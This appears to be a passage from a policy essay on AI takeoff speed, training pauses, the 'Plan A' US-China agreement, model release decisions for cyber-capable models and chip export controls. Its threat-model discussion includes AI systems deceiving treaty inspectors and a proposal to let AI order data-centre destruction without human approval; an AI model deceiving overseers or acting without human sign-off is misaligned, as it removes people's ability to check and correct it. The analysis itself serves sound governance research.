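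A shortage of chips doesn't remove the overhang either, because a company can move chips from serving customers to research. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo favours a rule limiting this, which would require companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research. If a company with that split moved all its chips to research, its research computing power would increase fivefold almost at once.

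OpenAI's purchases are therefore hard to reconcile with its 2023 argument. Altman pursued data-centre deals aggressively, and by one estimate cited in the essay, OpenAI has contracted twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. If OpenAI uses these chips as they arrive, none will sit idle, but having more chips could still allow a faster takeoff. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. OpenAI broke no promise by expanding alone, since the proposal was for a joint limit, but its expansion makes takeoff faster in the way that such a limit would prevent.

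### How much growth a pause stores up

The overhang objection to pausing says that some of the delay comes back as a jump. Suppose that the computing power in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year, and that governments stop all large runs for two years. If AI hardware grows 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, developers end the pause with 2.5² = 6.25 times as much of it. At the normal rate, training runs would need

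ln 6.25 / ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years

to grow by that factor. If developers can use all the hardware at once, the two-year pause sets them back by only 0.9 years, and 1.1 years of growth arrives on the day it ends.

The result depends heavily on how fast hardware grows during the pause. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. The next table includes that rate and a case in which growth stays at 3.3-fold for one year, as companies receive hardware they have already ordered, and then falls to 1.5-fold a year.

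| Hardware growth during the pause | Accumulated after two years | Years of normal growth stored up | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.25-fold | 0.5 | 1.5 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.25-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3-fold, then 1.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 year |
| 3.3-fold a year | 11-fold | 1.5 | 0.5 years |

If computing power kept growing at its current rate during a two-year pause, most of the delayed progress would arrive in a jump once the pause ended. How far investment would fall depends on what the pause stops. If companies expected to train no larger models, they would have less reason to build the largest data centres. But a ban on training would not reduce demand for existing models, which already exceeds what the supply of chips can meet. If the pause also limited chip production, much less computing power would accumulate and the jump would be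 much smaller.

Researchers would also keep improving their methods during a pause. An older takeoff forecast by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy combines hardware and software into *effective compute*, which is software efficiency multiplied by calculations per dollar and dollars spent. Suppose effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, including a tripling from better software. If hardware grows 3.3-fold a year during a two-year pause, the pause stores up 0.9 years of normal growth if methods don't improve at all, and 1.7 years if they improve as fast as usual. The figure for a ban on large training runs would probably fall between these, because researchers could still develop ideas on small models but couldn't test the ones that work only at scale.

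Developers would need time to use the hardware that had accumulated. Suppose each training run takes four months and can be at most three times as large as the one before. Training runs would then grow 27-fold a year until they caught up with the hardware, which would take a little over a year if hardware kept growing 3.3-fold a year. This is much more gradual than a jump on a single day, but still far faster than the usual fivefold growth a year.

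The timing of the pause determines whether this burst affects takeoff. If governments pause well before AI can automate research, the burst may be over by the time takeoff starts. If they pause just before that point, the burst happens during takeoff, when extra speed is most dangerous. The two years are valuable in either case because safety researchers can keep working during them. The objection is strongest when researchers can learn little from the models they already have.

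The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were too limited to test these calculations. Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If its chip supply grows as fast as the world's, at 3.3-fold a year, it will grow by about 15 percent in six weeks, which equals about a month of normal growth in the size of training runs. Anthropic could then in principle make up most of its delay by training on more chips in January.

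These pauses each covered a single company, so they mainly affected that company's position against rivals. They show that a leading developer can hold back its largest training runs for several weeks. They are little evidence of whether chip orders would fall in a longer pause, because no supplier would cut production over six weeks. Comparing the size of Anthropic's January run with that of the run it had planned for November would give some evidence of how quickly a developer uses what it accumulates during a pause.

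### A plan to slow takeoff by agreement

The most detailed proposal for slowing takeoff is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*. The project expects superintelligence in 2030 by default. Under Plan A, the United States and China would delay it until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026).

Scott Alexander, who helped with the project, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Because neither trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment until people can trust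 more powerful ones.

Alexander gives three reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the START treaties lasted a few decades. The parties might also fail to find about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those into a decisive advantage. Finally, chips and methods keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could then no longer verify any deal.

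Davidson describes Plan A as a pause in software progress from about 2030 during which computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The additional chips let developers get more capability from large models that reason in readable text, instead of from more efficient models that reason in internal signals nobody can read. But the plan deliberately builds up an overhang, which Davidson compares to stacking dry tinder inside a city while keeping a fire outside the gates.

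By the AI Futures Project's ratio, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and last about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the takeoff would be roughly 600 times as fast and last less than a day. Methods would accumulate too, since companies would have to publish their research, and an international consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Any country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start a takeoff of their own.

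The figure of less than a day is probably too low. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a takeoff needs ten experiments in a row and each takes at least a week, it will take at least ten weeks, however many chips the developer has. But a takeoff of ten weeks instead of a year would still leave governments much less time to react.

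How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Davidson notes that if an ordinary takeoff were already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly raise the risk. But if a chip shortage would otherwise prevent a rapid takeoff, and the risk of extinction were only 10 percent, the stored hardware could create a new danger.

As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the deal holds and 80 percent if it collapses. If the risk without a deal is 50 percent, the deal reduces risk as long as its chance of collapse is below 60 percent. If the risk without a deal is 10 percent, that chance must be below about 7 percent. So Plan A is much easier to justify in a regime where takeoff would be fast and dangerous without a deal.

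#### Destroying the stored hardware

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed after several years, developers could be racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore wants the parties to destroy the data centres they built under the deal if it breaks down, which would return them roughly to where they started.

Under the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction" scheme, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them. Its chips also stop working unless China keeps sending encrypted messages that authorise them to run. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. A country that started a secret takeoff would then lose the hardware it needed to finish.

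In his essay for Forethought, Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation before the takeoff ended, even though the violator might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the data centres quickly, before the violator could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to defend the sites. Destroying the chips alone wouldn't be enough, because a country with chip factories and robots could soon replace them, so the other side might have to destroy most of the physical economy as well.

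He worries most about whether a government would enforce the deal by destroying its rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. Here the same expectation would discourage enforcement, since the rival would destroy the government's own data centres in return. China might also prefer to race, because the exchange would leave it further behind. Both countries would lose their new data centres and keep only the chips they had stored since before the deal, so China's total would drop from about half of America's to a tenth.

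Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive, and Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that the plan's supporting material discusses the overhang. But the plan's main remedy is the threat of destruction, so the dispute is about whether governments would carry it out. An agreement would be much more stable if governments remained convinced of the danger than if their next leaders thought the risk exaggerated.

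#### Holding back chips instead of methods

Davidson leans towards the opposite order. Governments would first limit chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this proved unsafe, they could bring more chips into use. Switching from many chips to few would mean destroying expensive data centres, which people would resist. His argument relies on the same kind of persistence that makes a race hard to leave. When nobody knows which strategy is better, he would begin with the one that is easier to reverse.

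However, software advances also persist, because a government can destroy a data centre but can't make other countries forget a published method. Davidson accepts that better software would leak to secret projects, and proposes stronger security and favouring methods that work only with very large numbers of chips. In the comments on *AI 2040*, a contributor to the project argues for a similar variant of Plan A, with heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

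Another commenter there fears that freely publishing researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He thinks governments should restrict what researchers may publish, as they do for some military technology. The plan's defenders reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also wouldn't stop the two governments, since both would know the algorithm and either could run it in secret. If such an algorithm exists and researchers are close to finding it, limits on chips would slow takeoff only until they find it. If most progress depends on scale, the limits would work for much longer.

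The deal's politics could also affect how long it lasts. Plan A would give China published algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Davidson adds that if the deal collapsed and a race followed, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today. Fear of that outcome could lead an American government to abandon the agreement early.

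Some people reject Plan A because they don't expect superintelligence soon, and Zvi agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts the plan would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

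### How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

A leader gains more from the same lead when takeoff is faster, because the lead is then a larger share of the whole takeoff. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* starts from this idea. It suggests that a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution might have given one country a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough superiority to take over the world. If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years might be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about 4 months might be.

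The review then corrects its author's earlier mistake of treating the length of the lead as independent of the speed of progress. In the earlier example, a leader is six points ahead of a follower that gains one point a month. If a published discovery makes both developers ten times as fast at the same moment, the lead drops from six months to 18 days, and the leader gains nothing from the faster takeoff.

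The result is different if each developer speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The leader then gains ten points a month for six months before the follower reaches that level, and is 60 points ahead by then. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability is now ten times as large. So a fast takeoff makes a lead more valuable when the speed comes from systems the leader keeps to itself, but shortens the lead when it comes from progress that everyone shares.

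There are signs both that leading developers keep their advances to themselves and that those advances spread to rivals. When *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* appeared, only Anthropic's engineers could use its best model, Claude Mythos, for ordinary development work. But according to the same essay, Chinese developers rely substantially on American models, for instance to generate training data. One reader of the review argued that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader keep a growing number of discoveries secret. The reviewer agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but wasn't sure that it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

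This gives racing another way to sustain itself. If racing shortens takeoff and leads developers to keep their best systems private, each month of lead becomes more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to keep racing. Plan A would weaken this incentive while it held, because total transparency about research would leave little to keep private. If the plan collapsed, the incentive would be stronger than before. A government that discovers a rival's secret project after a week has missed about a fiftieth of a takeoff that lasts a year, but half of one that stored-up hardware has cut to two weeks.

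## Does releasing a model help attackers or defenders?

After training a model, a developer can keep it for its own staff, share it with selected partners, sell access to the public behind safeguards, or publish the weights. This choice determines who gets the model's capabilities, when, and at what price, and which uses the developer can block. Release decisions therefore help set the balance between offense and defense, and an estimate of that balance made before a release may be wrong after it.

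Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the software's makers get it six months before criminals do, they can repair many of the flaws before anyone exploits them. If both groups get it on the same day, the criminals can start at once, while the makers still have to write repairs and hospitals have to install them. Releasing the model to everyone at once is therefore much better for attackers than giving the makers a head start.

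### What happens when both sides do more

A single ratio, such as five to one in favour of attack, implies that the balance stays the same however much each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why it may not. In their model of software security, a defender's systems contain N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and neither search affects the other. The expected number of *zero days*, meaning flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't, is

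S = A × (N − D) / N.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. The number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but eventually helps the defender, who already knows about most of what the attacker finds.

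Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They also find it in ground invasions, where massing troops at a weak point helps the attacker until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. The pattern appears when a defender can protect any single point by covering it fully and eventually has enough resources to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions.

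Releasing a flaw-finding model to everyone raises both A and D, so its effect depends on where the two sides start. If each side was finding 20 of the 100 flaws and the model lets each find 60, zero days rise from 16 to 24. If defenders get the model first, D rises to 60 while A stays at 20, and zero days fall to 8. Once attackers get the model too, zero days rise to 24 if defenders are still at 60, but fall to 6 if defenders have found 90 flaws by then.

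In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools, though, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous, but that defenders would gain in the long run if their tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

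The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to fix it, so D should measure how many flaws defenders can fix, which may be far fewer than they can find.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender can eventually run out of flaws to find. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which attackers keep adapting to whatever defence they meet. The defender deploys an amount d of AI and the attacker an amount a. The probability of a breach is

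q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)].

Here q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side uses AI. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises with a, because AI makes attacks stronger. The function δ(a) measures how well each unit of defensive AI works. It falls as a rises, because attackers direct their AI at the defences they face. Bono calls this loss the *adversarial discount*. Finally, s is how much useful information the defender has, such as alerts from the systems it monitors.

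To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more attacking AI by the effect of a little more defensive AI:

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d) = h′(a)[1 + δ(a)ds] / [h(a)δ(a)s] + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a).

If R is below 1, an extra unit of defence lowers the chance of a breach by more than an extra unit of attack raises it. Before either side invests, the last term is zero and R is h′(0) / (δ(0)s). For any given a, R rises with d. As defence grows, another unit of it adds less compared with a stronger attack, and the attacker gains more by learning to get around the defence.

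The next table uses invented numbers. AI multiplies the strength of attacks by √(1 + a), δ(a) is 1/(1 + a/2), s is 1, and the initial chance of a breach is 30 percent.

| AI deployed by each side | R | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 27% |
| 8 | 1.52 | 33% |

Defence starts with an advantage, so the chance of a breach falls at first. Once R passes 1, further investment by both sides raises the chance again, and it ends up higher than before either side used AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has the opposite order, with attackers gaining first and defenders later. Other functions could give a different pattern, but the contrast shows that the long-run answer depends on whether software contains a limited stock of flaws. If it does, defenders can eventually fix nearly all of them, but if attackers can always find a new way around a defence,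 heavy investment may never make defenders safe.

Bono proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that attacking AI has diminishing returns and δ doesn't fall too fast. If the model has only one equilibrium overall, the two sides' investments converge to it from any starting point. R alone doesn't determine where that equilibrium lies, because it also depends on each side's costs and stakes.

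In this model, a defender's investment can also provoke the attack it is meant to stop. When AI was expensive to adopt, attackers might have kept to ordinary methods. Once defenders deployed AI, attackers had more to gain from learning to get around it, which could make it worthwhile for them to adopt AI too. Bono thinks this stage is over, because openly available models and cheap online services have reduced the fixed cost of adoption to almost nothing.

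Sharing information between systems can matter more than buying additional tools. Suppose an organisation has ten systems to protect and a fixed number of analysts, so each system gets a tenth of their attention. R starts ten times as high as it would with one system. If alerts from each system are fully useful for protecting the others, R starts no higher than it would with one system, and if they are half as useful, it starts 1.8 times as high. Bono argues, outside his formal model, that organisations will share too little with one another because each would get only part of the benefit.

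The model has one attacker and one defender, and assumes that all the defender's systems are alike. It measures AI by how intensively each side uses it, not by its cost, and Bono does not estimate R for any real network. The model is useful for release decisions because it shows which quantities to look at. Releasing an AI model can lower the attacker's costs, the defender's costs or both, and can change how much defenders learn from one another.

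### What defenders need in order to benefit

A release matters only to people who know how to use the capability and could not have got it otherwise. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who can apply published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps advanced laboratories that had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled users, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

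Defenders benefit from a release if it teaches them something new, enough of them work on a remedy, an effective remedy is possible, and they can spread it at reasonable cost. Software often meets these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically.

A hospital may take much longer to apply the same patch. It cannot easily switch off equipment that patients depend on, and it has to check that the update works with everything connected to that equipment. Bono lists uptime, compatibility and the number of systems among the reasons defenders take longer to safely repair a discovered flaw than attackers take to adapt. Physical systems can be even harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the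 systems.

In biology, there may be no remedy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which no vaccine exists. Publishing instructions for making such a pathogen would help attackers far more than it would help doctors. Even when scientists can develop a vaccine, manufacturers must produce it and health workers must give it to each person, which takes much longer than an automatic software update.

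Some misuse of AI exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't quickly change that habit. Software could try to detect artificial voices, but it might need to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws.

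Since then, AI models have become good at finding software flaws themselves, and defenders can fix those flaws with ordinary patches. The same general-purpose model could therefore help defenders in software and attackers in biology. A developer that controls access can try to block the biological uses, but one that publishes the weights makes both uses available.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and ask researchers which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That question is more useful for setting a rule for all developers than for predicting what one release will do.

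### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose defenders with a new model fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. After t months, the share still open is 2^(−t/2). If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 25 percent of the flaws are still open, and if they get it after seven months, 9 percent are.

These dates match an estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers offer only through services they control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that AISI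 thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

How much such a head start helps depends heavily on how fast defenders work. The next table shows the share of flaws still unfixed when attackers catch up.

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
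| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| No fix available | 100% | 100% |

A company that updates its own website might be in the first row and a hospital that is slow to update its systems in the third. A pathogen without a vaccine belongs in the last. A delay that nearly solves the problem for one group of defenders can leave another almost as exposed as before.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If defenders fixed half the remaining flaws every two months, that lag would have left 3 to 13 percent open, compared with 9 to 25 percent under the newer estimate. A restricted release therefore becomes less effective as the lag shrinks, unless defenders also speed up.

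The calculation is optimistic in several ways. Programmers keep adding flaws, and if a system starts with 1,000 and gains 50 a month, about 220 are still open after seven months instead of 88. An attacker may also need only one flaw, so fixing 91 percent doesn't reduce successful attacks by 91 percent. And only defenders who get the model, or who use software that somebody else has repaired with it, have a head start.

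The lag is uncertain. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its estimate rests on two models. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. That gap in scores doesn't translate directly into months, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown.

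Restricting a model might also lengthen the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may explain Kimi K3's weakness. If followers learn this way, a developer that withholds a model's cyber skills from the public also keeps those skills out of the followers' training data. Defenders would then have longer to prepare than the lag for publicly available models suggests.

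### What restricted access achieved in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the main real-world test of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would not release the model publicly, because it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to look for flaws in important software. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

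The first results showed that the model helped find many more flaws. Anthropic's late-May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model on version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

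Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and estimated that its findings so far included nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic said the number was low because the usual 90-day repair period had only recently begun, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

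These numbers allow a rough comparison with the worked example. If the average report was a month old and repairs continued at the same rate, maintainers would fix half of the remaining flaws every four and a half months. More than half would still be open after four months, and about a third after seven. If the average report was two weeks old, the halving time would be about 2.3 months, close to the two months in the example. Both estimates cover only reported flaws, and the 75 patches amount to 2 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic expected its scans to have uncovered.

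Companies repairing their own code were faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that staff and procedures limited repairs more than access to the most capable model did. If so, funding maintainers could improve defence more than another month of exclusive access would.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic withholds them because publishing details before users have updated their software would help attackers. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models, and the defenders'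 head start was shorter than it looked.

AISI's tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to carry out attacks, but finding flaws is a different skill. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Neither Anthropic's statistics nor AISI's tests show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such capabilities for defence. Wider access protects more systems but creates more opportunities for theft or misuse, so Anthropic required each new partner to meet its security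 standards.

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. This approach lets the public use the model for other purposes without delay, but it relies on safeguards that can distinguish attack from defence. Anthropic considers this difficult because the same cyber skill can serve both purposes, and said in June that no developer it knew of had sufficiently robust safeguards.

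### The case for openness, and its effect on the lead

Restricted release makes most defenders wait, and those with the least money and influence may wait longest. An open-weight model is available to all of them. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer, adapt it to its systems, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can inspect it in ways a closed service doesn't allow, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

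Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an attacker saves as much as a defender, so whether low prices help defence depends on which side was short of money and which can make better use of more attempts.

Supporters of openness also worry about concentrated power. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had far more power than everyone else. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), accepts that openness makes such a concentration of power less likely, but he worries more that it would shrink the leading developer's lead over its rivals.

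Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. If every developer has the same methods, only computing power and data separate them, so leads shrink and more developers work near the frontier. Suppose a leader needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a lead of a year, it can do this work and stay ahead, but with a lead of three months, doing the work would let a possibly less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

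More close competitors add to the danger, because only one has to be reckless. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

Openness may not always protect against concentrated power. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group that finds it could combine it with everyone else's published work and take the lead. Bostrom also doubts that many separate AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw. He is more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and to letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work.

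His argument applies somewhat differently to open-weight models from developers that are already behind. If a follower publishes its weights, the leader's lead over that follower stays the same, but its lead over everyone else can shrink to little more than that. This also limits how much time a careful leader can give defenders through a restricted release, to only about four months if a rival four months behind intends to publish its model.

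### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that controls access to a model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy and share the files, run them on computers that nobody monitors, and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They can also keep using the old version if the developer later publishes a safer one.

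A developer can release a restricted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out, so it has a reason to wait if it expects to learn more. Suppose that releasing the weights has an 80 percent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of doing harm worth 30. Releasing them immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If waiting six months would reveal which outcome to expect, but delaying the benefits would reduce the expected value by 1, the developer could release only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

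Waiting is worth much less if a rival will publish an equally capable model within those six months, because defenders then gain only the time until the rival's release. That time still helps if they can use it. A software company may be able to fix most of the known flaws in its products, but against a pathogen with no vaccine, waiting would mainly postpone the danger.

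## Do export controls hold rivals back or spread the technology?

An export control forbids companies to sell a rival country the chips it needs to train and run its own models, so it applies at an earlier stage than withholding a finished model. The control cuts the rival's supply at once, but it also makes chips more valuable there. Manufacturers then have more reason to produce chips, smugglers to bring them in, and researchers to find methods that use fewer of them.

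Export controls are most useful against a rival that depends on foreign chips, and each of these responses reduces that dependence. The controls can therefore remove the condition that made them a good idea. How much this matters depends on whether it happens before or after the period in which a lead in AI is decisive.

### How long before domestic chips catch up?

Suppose a rival gets 100 units of AI chips a year, 10 of which it makes itself. Without controls, its total supply grows 30 percent a year. With controls, only the 10 domestic units remain, but the country's manufacturers no longer face foreign competition, and their output grows 60 percent a year. After t years the rival gets 100 × 1.3^t units without controls and 10 × 1.6^t with them. The two are equal when

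t = ln 10 / ln(1.6 / 1.3) ≈ 11 years.

Under export controls, the rival has fewer chips before that date and more afterwards. The next table shows its yearly supply as a percentage of what it would have had without controls.

| Growth of domestic output | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Controlled supply overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Never |
| 45% a year | 14% | 19% | 24% | 37% | After 21 years |
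| 60% a year | 19% | 35% | 53% | 121% | After 11 years |
| 80% a year | 27% | 70% | 135% | 497% | After 7 years |

If the decisive period comes in year 3, the controls will have cut the rival's supply by more than 70 percent in every row. If it comes in year 12, they will have cut supply by almost two thirds in the second row and multiplied it by five in the last. The outcome also depends on how much the rival already makes when the controls begin. If it makes 30 of its 100 units and domestic output grows 60 percent a year, it catches up in less than six years.

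The first broad US controls date from October 2022, so year 6 is 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research. Year 8 is 2030, when the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence by default. If the rival's domestic chip industry grew 60 percent a year, the controls would still be holding it back in both years. But if a pause delayed superintelligence until 2040 without limiting chip production, the rival would by then be getting about four times as many chips as it would have without controls. No industry is likely to grow that fast for 18 years, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a long pause could undo the benefit of an early export control.

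Chips stay useful for several years, so the rival's stock of chips matters as well as its yearly supply. In the first five years, the rival gets 158 units under controls, compared with 904 without them. Its cumulative supply under controls takes about 14 years to catch up.

### What the United States restricted, and what still got through

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed weaker chips that it could still sell there. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on one of these, the H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). After the 2023 rules blocked the H800, Nvidia offered the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and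 Reddie, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Tencent used software and modelling techniques to get more out of the H20 for its Hunyuan-Large model.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, one of these weaker chips, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. That summer the administration reversed course and agreed to license H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

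One argument for such sales is that they take customers from Chinese manufacturers. In the worked example, suppose selling weaker chips gives the rival another 40 units a year, growing at 30 percent, and cuts the growth of its domestic output from 60 to 45 percent. The rival then has more chips than under a full ban for about nine years, and fewer after that. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. With these numbers, he would be right only if the decisive period were at least nine years away.

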